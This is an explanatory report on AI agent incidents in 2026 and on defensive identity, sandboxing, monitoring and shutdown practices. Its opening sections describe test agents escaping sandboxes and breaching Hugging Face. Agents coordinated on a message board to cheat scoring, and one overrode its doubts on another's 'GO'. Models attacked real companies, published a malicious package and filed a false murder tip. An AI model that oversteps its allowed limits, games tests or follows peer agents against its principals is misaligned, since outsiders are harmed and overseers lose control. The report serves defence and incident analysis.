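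On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. It was traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised the responders that they did not need to stop it. After the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents were back on the internet.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes. To do this, they used passwords and keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and previously unknown flaws in the company's software. They obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also stored material in an account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name, and took over an application that a customer had hosted on Modal, a cloud service. Modal says its own platform stayed secure.

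Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and the next day its staff linked it to the attack and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

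According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. They worked out a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it. That effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test didn't perform a check that the agents had read about in the public version.

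### Anthropic's tests on the live internet

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

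- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Over four runs it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It also deleted records, according to Anthropic's later assessment.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
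- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding in its written reasoning that the company was real.

Anthropic found these incidents on 24 July, although the earliest dated from April. The two companies it could reach at first had noticed nothing.

The office of US Representative Casar complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether these were the only incidents. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found another incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. It has not yet assessed a further incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

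### How long victims waited

Not every incident involved a breach of an outside system. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems but called the delay in telling them unacceptable.

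TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, includes several other cases. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and puts the likely total above 80. About half reached an outside party. Those affected included Australia's Medicare public health insurance portal and forms at the US State Department. The higher total is his own tally, and his firm sells tools for investigating such incidents, so that figure is a rough guide at best.

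| Case | What the agents reached | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Production servers, some internal data, four private repositories | 9 days from the first break-in until OpenAI told the company |
| Anthropic: first three test incidents | Three organisations' live systems | About three months from the earliest until Anthropic found it |
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | Outside systems | About seven months until Anthropic found it |
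| Anthropic: Philadelphia police | A public form for tips | 81 days until Anthropic told the police |
| OpenAI: Medicare | An Australian government portal | 84 days until OpenAI told Australia |
| Google: Gemini | Three companies | About four months until Google confirmed it |

In the cases with public dates, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and another nine to tell the police. It notified its testing partner and the companies three days after identifying the first three incidents. A rule requiring developers to report within a day would have shortened these waits only slightly. According to the TechRadar article, organisations often delete logs after 90 days, so a victim who learns of an incident after three months may have no evidence left to examine.

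### Testing the definition on hard cases

The cases from Anthropic's tests count as control incidents, though one could argue that the models simply followed instructions. The operator had told them to attack something and had wrongly told them they were offline. But nobody directed them to attack real companies, and any test inside a simulation surely has an unwritten policy against harming outsiders. The agencies' examples also include exploiting a weakness caused by human error, as the National Law Review notes, so an operator's mistake doesn't excuse the agent.

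Instructions from other agents are harder to classify. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent noted in its reasoning that its task did not cover attacking an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. If a message from a fellow agent counts as an instruction from an adversary, the action was instructed and falls outside the definition. A group of agents could then turn any uninstructed action into an instructed one by passing messages. It is more sensible to treat the group as a single source, since the definition covers "one or more" agents. Nobody outside the group gave the order, so the action counts as uninstructed.

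Whether the false murder tip was an incident or a near-miss depends on the meaning of "significant". Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details and making destructive submissions, but The Pulse of NH reports that they left the model free to fill in forms. Inventing evidence for a murder inquiry plainly breaks an unwritten policy. Judged by the action itself, which gives a more useful record, the tip was an incident. Calling it a near-miss because very little came of it would make the classification depend on how good the police's spam filter was.

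OpenAI's early warnings show why the near-miss category is useful. The agent that tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May did no damage, but its attempt revealed a task that could not be completed and a route that later agents would use. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

The TechRadar article objects that leaving out hijacked agents creates a blind spot for companies that merely use AI. A victim does need to respond in much the same way to both kinds of incident, but the distinction helps to find the cause. If planted text caused the bad refund, the shop should look at how untrusted text reaches the agent. If nobody planted anything, a filter for suspicious tickets would not have helped. A company should count both kinds in its own records and keep them apart when it decides what to fix.

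### Faulty infrastructure or faulty models

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. There are good reasons for this view. The models had been told they were offline, they used basic methods, and they kept working on the exercise they had been given. Proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. OpenAI's agents did escape from a sandbox, but infrastructure failed there too: many agents shared one credential, their package server could reach the internet, and staff let a run continue after an alert.

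Anthropic has since revised its assessment of the models. Its July account relied on their written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. For a fuller assessment, Anthropic reran the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results without the preceding history were much more likely to identify those results as coming from real systems. Anthropic now describes two faults: reasoning biased towards continuing, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

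According to the July account, the newest model had stopped once it recognised a real target, but in most reruns the same model continued its attack. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would harm a real company. Anthropic published these findings even though they count against its earlier, more favorable explanation, which is a reason to take them seriously. METR has signed an agreement to investigate independently.

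The two companies' evidence about training differs. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems beyond the task became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face case, and that training had rewarded them. Impossible tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic found no increase in biased reasoning over training and no single cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause.

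Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. That is probably true of break-ins on this scale, but ordinary agents do sometimes exceed their task. Haiku 4.5 invented a murder tip without being told to attack anything, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing routine maintenance.

The software around a model also affects how often it oversteps. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. When it ran the models with the harness and standing instructions from its ChatGPT product, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI designed the test itself and knew what had gone wrong, so the figure may make its products look safer than they are. Even a much smaller reduction would matter to a company that rents its model, because it can choose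 the harness and instructions but can't retrain the model.

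## Agent identity and delegated authority

A company that rents its model still decides which credentials its agent carries. Those credentials limit what a hijacked or reckless agent can reach, and they determine whether anyone can later work out who was responsible. Identity and access management, the branch of security that deals with credentials, distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may do what it asks.

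Delegation means passing limited authority from a person or system to an agent, or from one agent to another. When the shop's support manager puts the refund agent to work, she delegates part of her authority to pay refunds. The quickest but worst way to do this is to give the agent her password.

### What a shared password hides

Suppose she does so, and a week later the payment log shows a £900 refund from her account to an unfamiliar card at 14:05. She may have issued the refund herself. The agent may have misread a ticket, a fraudster may have planted text in one, or a thief may have found the password in the agent's configuration file. The log entry looks the same in all four cases, so the manager can't use it to prove her innocence, and she could blame the agent even if she issued the refund herself.

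The shop has lost non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that whoever took an action can't credibly deny it. NIST says in its post of 27 August 2026 that this is especially important for payments and health records.

An API key is a long string of characters that belongs to a program, which presents it instead of a password. The key doesn't prove who is presenting it, and people often leave keys in configuration files, notes and logs that many others can read. If the shop's refund agent, stock system and accounting software share one key, nobody can tell from the log which one acted. The shop also can't cancel the key without stopping all three, so someone who discovers a leak at night has a reason to wait until morning to cancel it.

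According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. The paper also cites an analysis that found 144 non-human identities for every human one in company systems. That count isn't limited to AI agents, so it mostly shows how much automated access already exists that an agent might come across.

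The August post lists five faults in the way organisations give agents access:

| Fault | Why it matters | What NIST suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People share credentials with agents | Nobody can tell the person from the agent | A separate identifier, credentials and permissions for each agent, tied to whoever operates it |
| Keys and tokens last too long | Anyone who copies one can use it, even after the agent's job has ended | Short-lived credentials that work at one service |
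| Access is too broad | Agents try several routes to a goal and may use unexpected tools or data | Permissions fitted to the job, and better management of credentials across the company |
| Agents run under a person's local account | The agent impersonates the user and inherits her access | A secured harness or a sandbox on the user's machine |
| Organisations rely too much on human approval | Consent fatigue makes the approvals meaningless | Fewer requests, for example by approving a planned set of actions |

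NIST stresses that identity systems have had these problems for decades. Agents make the problems worse because they act faster and less predictably than the people and programs those systems were built for.

### An identity for the refund agent

The alternative is easiest to follow through a single ticket. A customer writes that order 5512, which cost £40, never arrived.

The shop first has to decide what "the agent" is. The model isn't enough to identify it, because thousands of other companies may be using the same one. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model from the agent, which is a particular configuration of instructions and tools, and from the workload, which is one running copy of the agent (the shop might have fifty at once). They also define a delegated identity, which is the authority a copy holds on somebody's behalf. To investigate a bad refund, the shop needs to know which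 configuration was running, which copy made the request and whom it was acting for.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) covers the running copy. When a copy starts, an identity service checks facts about it, such as which machine it is on and which program it is running, and issues a signed identity document that soon expires. The copy can then prove its identity without a stored password that could leak. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is a newer effort that builds on this work so that programs can identify themselves to each other across systems. The shop would need that if its agent ran on its own server and its payment service ran in someone else's cloud.

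Another standard, SCIM, automates the opening and closing of accounts. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the concept paper that began NIST's project on the subject, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) suggest using SCIM to create, update and revoke agents' identities. When the shop retires the refund agent, SCIM could close the agent's accounts in every connected system, including any that staff have forgotten.

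All this proves that the right program is running, but not what it will do next. A hijacked refund agent has the same identity as one that hasn't been hijacked.

### A token for one refund

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. The app receives a token with limited permissions and never learns your password. An agent can use the same method:

1. The refund agent's harness presents its identity document to the shop's authorization server, the program that issues tokens.
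2. It asks for permission to refund order 5512.
3. The authorization server checks what the manager has delegated to the agent and issues a signed token.
4. The harness attaches the token to the refund request. The payment service checks the signature, the expiry time and the limits before it pays.

The token might contain the following:

- **Holder:** refund agent, copy 17
- **Acting for:** the support manager
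- **Accepted by:** the payment service only
- **Permits:** refunds of up to £40 on order 5512, to the card that paid for it
- **Expires:** 14:10, five minutes after issue

The payment log can now record that the agent acted on the manager's authority, rather than that the manager acted. The harness holds the token and the model never needs to see it, so planted text can't make the model reveal it.

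Traditional OAuth tokens express permissions as broad labels called scopes, such as "refunds". Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) also allow structured details, so this token can specify an order and an amount. OAuth 2.1, still a draft when Booth and colleagues described it in February 2026, combines OAuth 2.0 with later security improvements and drops some weaker methods. A companion standard, OpenID Connect, handles logins, and the shop would use it to verify that the person delegating authority is the manager.

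The token's narrow permission limits the damage from misuse more than its short lifetime does. An agent making ten refunds a minute could pay 50 before a five-minute token for all refunds expired. Someone who stole the token for order 5512 could only send £40 back to the customer who had paid it. The payment service must still keep a running total of refunds for the order, because otherwise the agent could use a token for "up to £40" several times in five minutes.

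### Proof that the holder is the rightful one

An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties the token to one holder.

The harness creates a linked pair of keys, one public and one private, and doesn't share the private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For each request, the harness uses the private key to sign a short message that includes the address it is calling, the type of request and the time. The payment service checks that the signature matches the fingerprint. A thief who copies the token from a log can't use it, because he can't produce that signature.

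NIST expects DPoP to prevent many thefts of this kind from succeeding. It won't help if the thief controls the machine that holds the private key. It also doesn't stop prompt injection, because in that case the rightful holder makes the bad request.

### Less authority at each hand-over

In a larger shop, a coordinating agent receives the ticket, asks a lookup agent for the order and asks the refund agent to pay. At each hand-over the new agent should receive no more authority than the one before it had, and usually much less. If *A*ₖ is the set of actions that the agent at position *k* in the chain may take, the rule is:

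*A*ₖ₊₁ ⊆ *A*ₖ

Otsuka and colleagues call this scope attenuation. The lookup agent, for instance, receives permission only to read order 5512. If planted text in the order notes causes it to request a refund, the payment service rejects the request.

The rule is not enough when a permission can be used up. Suppose the coordinating agent may refund £100 in total and gives each of three refund agents a limit of £100. Each hand-over obeys the rule because no agent has more authority than the coordinator, yet together they can pay out £300. To prevent this, the coordinator has to divide its allowance between them, or the payment service has to keep one total for the whole group.

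The payment service also needs information about how a request began. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, carry this information from one program to the next. The token would show the payment service that the request came from the refund agent and that the chain of requests began with a ticket about order 5512. The service could then reject a refund on any other order, even if the refund agent had permission to issue it.

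### A policy check outside the model

The token records what the manager delegated at 14:05. By 14:07 the courier may have recorded a delivery, or a clerk may have refunded the order by hand. Before paying, the payment service can therefore check with a separate decision service whether this agent, acting for this manager, may refund £40 on this order now. The decision service applies the shop's written rules to the shop's current records and returns yes or no.

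AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation specification, sets a common format for that question and answer. The shop can then keep its rules in one place instead of rewriting them inside every tool, and it can change the decision service without changing the tools.

The decision service is conventional software, so the same request and records always produce the same answer, and a persuasive ticket has no effect on it. But if its rules accept the agent's claims as true, such as "reason: parcel lost", a fraudster who fools the model also gets past the check. The service should therefore read the courier's record itself.

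*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) gives an example of such rules in a form that software can evaluate. A shopping agent may place orders but may not open the shop's administration pages. It has an hourly activity limit and a cap on the value of each transaction, works only between 08:00 and 20:00 Zurich time, and may not delegate to another agent. The software blocks any action the rules don't mention, and prohibitions override permissions. Kroehl works for MolTrust, a company that runs a system of this kind, but the shop could write similar rules without it. The time window alone would keep an agent that misread a returns policy from losing money overnight.

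### Taking authority back

If the manager discovers at 02:00 that the agent is paying wrong refunds, she needs to withdraw its authority at once. Disabling the agent's identity stops the authorization server from issuing new tokens, but existing tokens keep working until they expire. At ten refunds of £40 a minute, an agent with a one-hour token for all refunds could still pay out £24,000 after she acts. If each token covered only one order, the agent could pay refunds only on tickets that were already open.

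The payment service can close this gap by checking on every request whether the manager has revoked the token. The shop must then decide what happens when that check is unavailable. Kroehl's design refuses the request, which protects the money but stops legitimate refunds. A customer can wait an hour for £40, so the shop should probably refuse the request too. The choice would be harder for a hospital whose agent looks up patients' allergies.

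Revocation also has to reach every service the agent has logged into and every agent it has passed authority to. Participants discussed this problem at a NIST workshop in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use several connected services, and that the workshop report lists credential revocation among the areas that need more attention. The security vendor Kiteworks found that 60% of organisations could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent, according to Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*. Both companies sell products in this area, so the exact figure deserves some doubt.

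Cancelling a token doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it. If the refund agent has emailed a customer's address to a stranger, cancelling the token won't get the address back.

### How ready the standards are

The Model Context Protocol, which the shop might use to connect the courier's tracking tool, has no identity system of its own. Booth and colleagues explain that it relies on OAuth for authorization, following the draft of OAuth 2.1. The refund agent can therefore get a limited token from the courier's authorization server when it connects to the tracking tool, so the shop doesn't have to leave a permanent courier key in a file. Under the protocol's specification, tool makers also should not use its question-asking feature to collect sensitive information.

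The protocol does not govern what a tool does with a request after receiving it. A tool that uses the protocol correctly may still run on a single key with full access, and the client calling it has no way to detect this from its side of the connection.

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues judged how well existing standards serve agents:

| Standard | Verdict | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
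| SPIFFE and WIMSE | Available | Establish identity but don't authorize anything |
| OAuth 2.0 | Partial | Handles one hand-over well, but not a chain of them |
| Model Context Protocol | Partial | Leaves identity to other standards by design |
| A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents | Partial | Protects the integrity of signed messages, with gaps in token lifetime, scope and consent |
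| SAML, an older login standard | Fails | Assumes a person using a web browser |

NIST still described WIMSE as emerging four months later, so calling it "available" is generous. The general pattern is still convincing. Programs can already prove their identity, and a company can use existing tools to delegate limited authority to a single agent, but difficulties begin when that agent delegates to another.

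Consumers' own agents are also a problem, because an online shop can't tell a customer from her shopping agent if the agent logs in with her password. NIST says the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early stages of looking at credentials that would identify an agent and tie it to its user. NIST also accepts that people will go on sharing passwords until the secure method is just as easy.

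### NIST's ten design tenets

NIST set out what a complete system should achieve in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a post of 27 October that Harold Booth wrote with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The February concept paper had drawn more than 600 responses, and the authors used them to shape ten tenets for business and consumer agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises what the tenets require between them:

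- Each agent has an identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for.
- Investigators can trace the agent back to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The system keeps what an agent may do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- A record of its actions exists that the agent can't alter and that reveals any tampering.

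The refund agent described above meets most of these requirements. To meet the rest, it would need a person to approve large refunds, and logs stored where the agent can't reach them. The payment service and the authorization server already produce suitable logs, because each records the requests it receives independently of the agent. The Mitiga executive who wrote in TechRadar about victims of agent incidents complains that the US agencies, in their October practices, tell developers to monitor the model, harness, host and network, but leave out identity systems and tokens. That is a real omission, because an agent that tampers with its own logs will still appear in the payment service's logs.

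The tenets work in combination. NIST illustrates this with the confused deputy, and the fraudster who forges a manager's approval in a ticket shows why several protections are needed. Delegation ties the agent's authority to the ticket's order, and least privilege caps the refund at £40. The policy sits outside the model, so the forged approval can't change it, and a deterministic check refuses him however often he rewords his text. If the shop used only short-lived tokens, the agent could still get a new one and pay him.

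NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and its project aims to close the gap. NIST plans demonstrations in business and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. For now, a product sold as "agent identity" may not satisfy all ten tenets.

Booth and colleagues raised some of the unsolved problems in February. They asked how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how a system can determine whether a user may see a sensitive answer that an agent has combined from several harmless sources. In its response to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) said that people and agents expect fine-grained control from identity systems whose deployment is still maturing.

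### Valid permission and the original purpose

NIST's strategy is to adapt the identity systems that companies already have. This makes practical sense because the standards exist, engineers know how to use them, and they address faults involved in many failures. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a stray key with far too much access, a problem that could be fixed without a new approach to identity.

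Several commenters on NIST's August post were not satisfied. One argued that a system grants permission at a single moment, but the agent may then switch tools, delegate to another agent or find a different route to the same goal. Even if every identity is known and every permission is valid, the operator may lose track of whether the work still falls within what she originally authorized. Another wrote that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies wants systems to establish authority for each consequential action and refuse the action if they can't.

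Combinations of permissions can cause the same problem. Biometric Update's *AI agents operating continuously at machine speed are breaking human-centric IAM* describes research by KuppingerCole Analysts in which agents combine individually legitimate permissions in unintended ways. Suppose the shop also lets an agent update delivery addresses and resend lost parcels. If a dishonest ticket leads the agent to change an address and then resend a parcel, a thief gets free goods. A system that checks each request separately would approve both, because each is routine.

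Many of these critics have something to sell, including Forbes's company and Ping Identity, which commissioned the KuppingerCole research and markets a product for controlling agents as they run. Otsuka and colleagues make a similar case but go further, arguing that a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do, and that identity systems for agents need to be designed from first principles.

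Whether the critics are right depends largely on whether somebody can write the purpose as a condition that software can test. "Refund lost parcels" is such a purpose, because the decision service can look up the courier's record. "Don't resend a parcel within a week of an address change" is another. Existing tools can enforce such purposes if the shop checks each important action, not only the login. Andre Durand, Ping Identity's chief executive, wants control at the moment of action too, and the policy check that NIST recommends can provide much of it.

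Other purposes can't be handled this way. For example, the shop might let an agent read customer records to find out why deliveries are late, and the agent might also use them to compile a marketing list. It has permission to open each record, and no field in the request shows how it intends to use the contents. A second model could monitor whether the agent keeps to its purpose, but attackers might fool that model too. Otsuka and colleagues list verifying intent among five gaps that no current technology closes.

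A human clerk with a valid login poses the same problem, because she can copy customer records for her own use. Companies accept this risk because she knows she could lose her job or be taken to court. An agent has no job to lose, so the shop has more reason to limit the agent's permissions to what the task requires rather than rely on trust.

The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. NIST calls identity a foundation and says that guardrails in the model are insufficient, but it doesn't claim that a valid login proves good conduct. Otsuka and colleagues overstate the case for starting again, since by their own account SPIFFE is ready for production and OAuth handles a single hand-over well. But the critics are right that identity has a real limit, because an agent can still do the wrong thing while a perfect identity system accurately records its actions.

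### Chains across several companies

Inside one company, the same people control the authorization server, the rules and the payment service, but this is no longer true when agents from different companies work together. Suppose the refund agent asks the courier's claims agent for compensation, and the claims agent asks an agent at the courier's insurer to pay. The shop's manager authorized a claim of £40 for order 5512, and the insurer has to decide whether the request it received was made under that authorization.

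*What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post by the access-control vendor Permit.io, describes how a user's limits usually get lost between agents: when agent A calls agent B and B calls service C, C sees B's credential but often not the original user's limits. Suppose a shop's agent asks a courier's agent to file a claim with an insurer. The insurer can tell that the request comes from the courier's agent, but it has only that agent's claim that the shop authorized it. Someone who hijacks the courier's agent can therefore file false claims for customers who never complained.

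Passing along the whole chain of delegation would help, but Otsuka and colleagues find no deployed standard for verifying a chain with several hand-overs.

**Trust.** The insurer would have to rely on signatures from the shop, a company it has never dealt with. One commenter on NIST's post, from the security company Hushmesh, points out that anyone who accepts an agent's credential also depends on the issuing company's operators, keys and policy systems. Each company in the chain adds more of these dependencies.

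Authority should narrow each time it is delegated, but an insurer can only check this if everyone involved describes authority in the same terms. If a shop's token permits a "refund" and the insurer's rules concern "claim payments", software can't determine whether one is narrower than the other unless people have agreed how the two terms correspond.

**Revocation.** The shop can cancel its own agent's token but not the one that the courier's agent holds at the insurer, so the claim may go through even after the manager has withdrawn it.

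The evidence about a bad payment is split among three companies, because each logs its own part. Working out what happened means getting and matching records from all three, and each may have a reason to blame the others. A fuller shared record would make this easier but would also show the insurer more about the shop's customer than it needs to know.

Existing proposals address parts of this problem. A2A lets agents from different makers find each other and check signed descriptions, but leaves authorization to other protocols. The OpenID Foundation has proposed ways to mark a request as made on a person's behalf and have that person confirm it through a separate channel. Otsuka and colleagues object that people can't confirm requests as fast as agents make them.

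In Kroehl's system, each agent holds a digital identifier that it controls with its own key, and signed statements of its authority. Anyone can follow the chain of statements back to its start and check that each step narrowed the authority, without asking a central service. MolTrust has run the system since March 2026. The system could let the insurer verify that the shop authorized a £40 claim, but the insurer would still have to decide whether to believe a shop it doesn't know. Kroehl also acknowledges that his own organisation runs the reference registry, so participants still partly depend on a central party.

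NIST's project won't settle the matter soon. Booth and colleagues chose to begin with agents inside a company, where the owner has more control. That is sensible, but it postpones the hardest case, which is external agents from untrusted sources.

Until then, the shop can keep its manager's authority out of other companies' systems. Its agent submits a claim to the courier just as a customer would, and the courier decides under its own rules whether to pay. The courier then makes a separate claim on its insurer under their contract. Each company checks only the partner it already knows. This is slower and loses some of the convenience of using agents, but a hijacked agent at the courier can't spend the shop's money.

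## Isolation, monitoring and incident response

Narrow credentials limit what an agent can ask other systems to do, but not what its code does on the machine where it runs. Somebody also still has to notice and stop an agent that misuses a narrow permission. Isolation, logging and shutdown address these problems without relying on the model to behave well. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) bases its design on the assumption that an attacker already controls everything the agent decides.

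For example, the refund agent might also compare the courier's weekly spreadsheet of lost parcels with the shop's orders by writing and running short scripts. Text planted in the spreadsheet, or a simple mistake, could then lead the agent to run harmful code on the shop's server.

### Sandboxes

Every program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, use memory and send data over a network. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the machine the agent's code shares with other programs.

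| Type | How it works | What it stops | What the script still shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process sandbox | The operating system restricts one program to certain files and kernel functions | A script opening the shop's accounts folder | The kernel, and anything on the machine that the rules don't cover |
| Container | The script gets its own view of files, processes and the network | A script seeing or disturbing the shop's other programs | The kernel |
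| Virtual machine | Software imitates a whole computer, which has its own kernel | A script using a kernel flaw to get straight into the shop's server | The hardware and the software that imitates the computer |

Containers share a kernel, so one kernel flaw can be enough to break their isolation. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends stronger isolation for code that an agent writes. Kata Containers runs each workload in a small virtual machine. gVisor puts an extra layer between the code and the real kernel, which slows down programs that make many kernel requests.

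The contents of the sandbox matter as much as its type. If the shop keeps its payment key in the agent's virtual machine, the virtual machine protects the server but not the shop's money. The shop should keep keys out of the sandbox and use a new sandbox for each spreadsheet, so that nothing planted by one file remains when the agent opens the next. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests using proxies (programs that relay requests) to add credentials to the agent's outgoing requests, so that the agent never holds them.

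A sandbox can't stop an agent that handles refunds from issuing a wrong one, because the agent needs access to the refund tool to do its job. If a spreadsheet it reads falsely lists a parcel as lost, the agent will refund the order even if it is perfectly isolated.

### Network limits

An allowlist blocks connections to all outside servers except those listed. The refund agent might need four entries: the order system, the payment service, the courier and the company that hosts the model. The sandbox where its scripts run needs no entries, so a script that tries to send customers' addresses to a stranger's server can't connect.

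Each entry may also give an agent access to whatever the listed service can reach. OpenAI's agents reached the internet this way, through the company's package server. The NCSC therefore advises organisations to consider the services an agent can reach indirectly as well as directly.

Data can also leave through the permitted connections. Everything in the prompt goes to the model's provider, and the agent's replies go to customers, so planted text might get the agent to include one customer's address in a reply to another. Podala Narasimha uses a rule of thumb, which he credits to Willison and Meta, that serious harm typically requires a session to combine untrusted text, access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and a way to communicate externally or change something. The refund agent has all three. Fixed wording for its replies would close most of the outgoing channel, but the agent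 could still pay refunds, so the shop would need tight limits on its tokens.

### Logs that the agent can't alter

The shop needs records that other systems write and the agent can't reach. The NCSC wants organisations to keep transcripts of the agent's work alongside access logs, proxy records and network traffic, and to be able to analyse them in near real time and afterwards. It also advises making logs immutable where possible, so that nobody can edit or delete an entry once it has been written.

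Investigators can't reliably fill gaps in the record by running the agent again, because agents' behaviour is hard to reproduce. This problem came up at NIST's May workshop, according to ExecutiveGov.

The shop can use logs to trigger alarms, although logs don't block anything themselves. For example, an alarm could sound within minutes if the agent misreads the returns policy and starts paying refunds unusually fast. A single fraudulent refund of £40 would not set off this alarm, because it looks like every other refund. The shop could also add a canary, such as a fake order that no real ticket mentions, so that if the agent ever opens it, the shop knows something has gone wrong.

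### Shutdown

Stopping the agent's program may not be enough, because its credentials may still work and refunds it has already requested may be waiting in a queue. The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can also cut off the agent's network access and its connection to the model. Podala Narasimha wants a single, rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its running copies, quarantines its network and ends its open sessions. A manager who has to find four separate controls at 02:00 will lose time, and each minute costs the shop £400.

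Some credentials are outside the shop's control. In October 2026 OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys for outside AI providers had been exposed, and users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article sponsored by the security firm BeyondTrust, concludes from the incident that only the provider that issued a key can cancel it, and that the account holder, who may not know about the leak, has to request the cancellation.

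Shutting down too much also causes problems. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations may suspend whole systems unnecessarily if they can't tell how far an incident has spread. If the shop runs fifty copies of the agent and can't tell which one is misbehaving, it has to stop all fifty, and honest customers have to wait for their money.

Automatic limits act sooner than a manager can. In Podala Narasimha's design, a circuit breaker halts the agent and calls a person after repeated failed repairs or repeated refusals. He considers runaway loops the most likely harm because they can happen without an attacker.

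### Reversible actions

The shop could hold each refund for 12 hours before sending the money. When the manager arrives after the eight hours of overnight mistakes, she can cancel all 4,800 refunds without losing any money. Every honest customer would also wait half a day longer, which is acceptable for a £40 refund but might not be for a £2,000 one.

Software teams do something similar when an agent proposes a change and a person merges it into the live system, keeping a history so the team can undo the change. Podala Narasimha recommends offering a "propose" version of every tool that changes something.

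A delay is useful only if somebody checks the queue before the delay ends. Holding refunds also does nothing about data the agent has already disclosed.

### Two penetration tests

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agent products.

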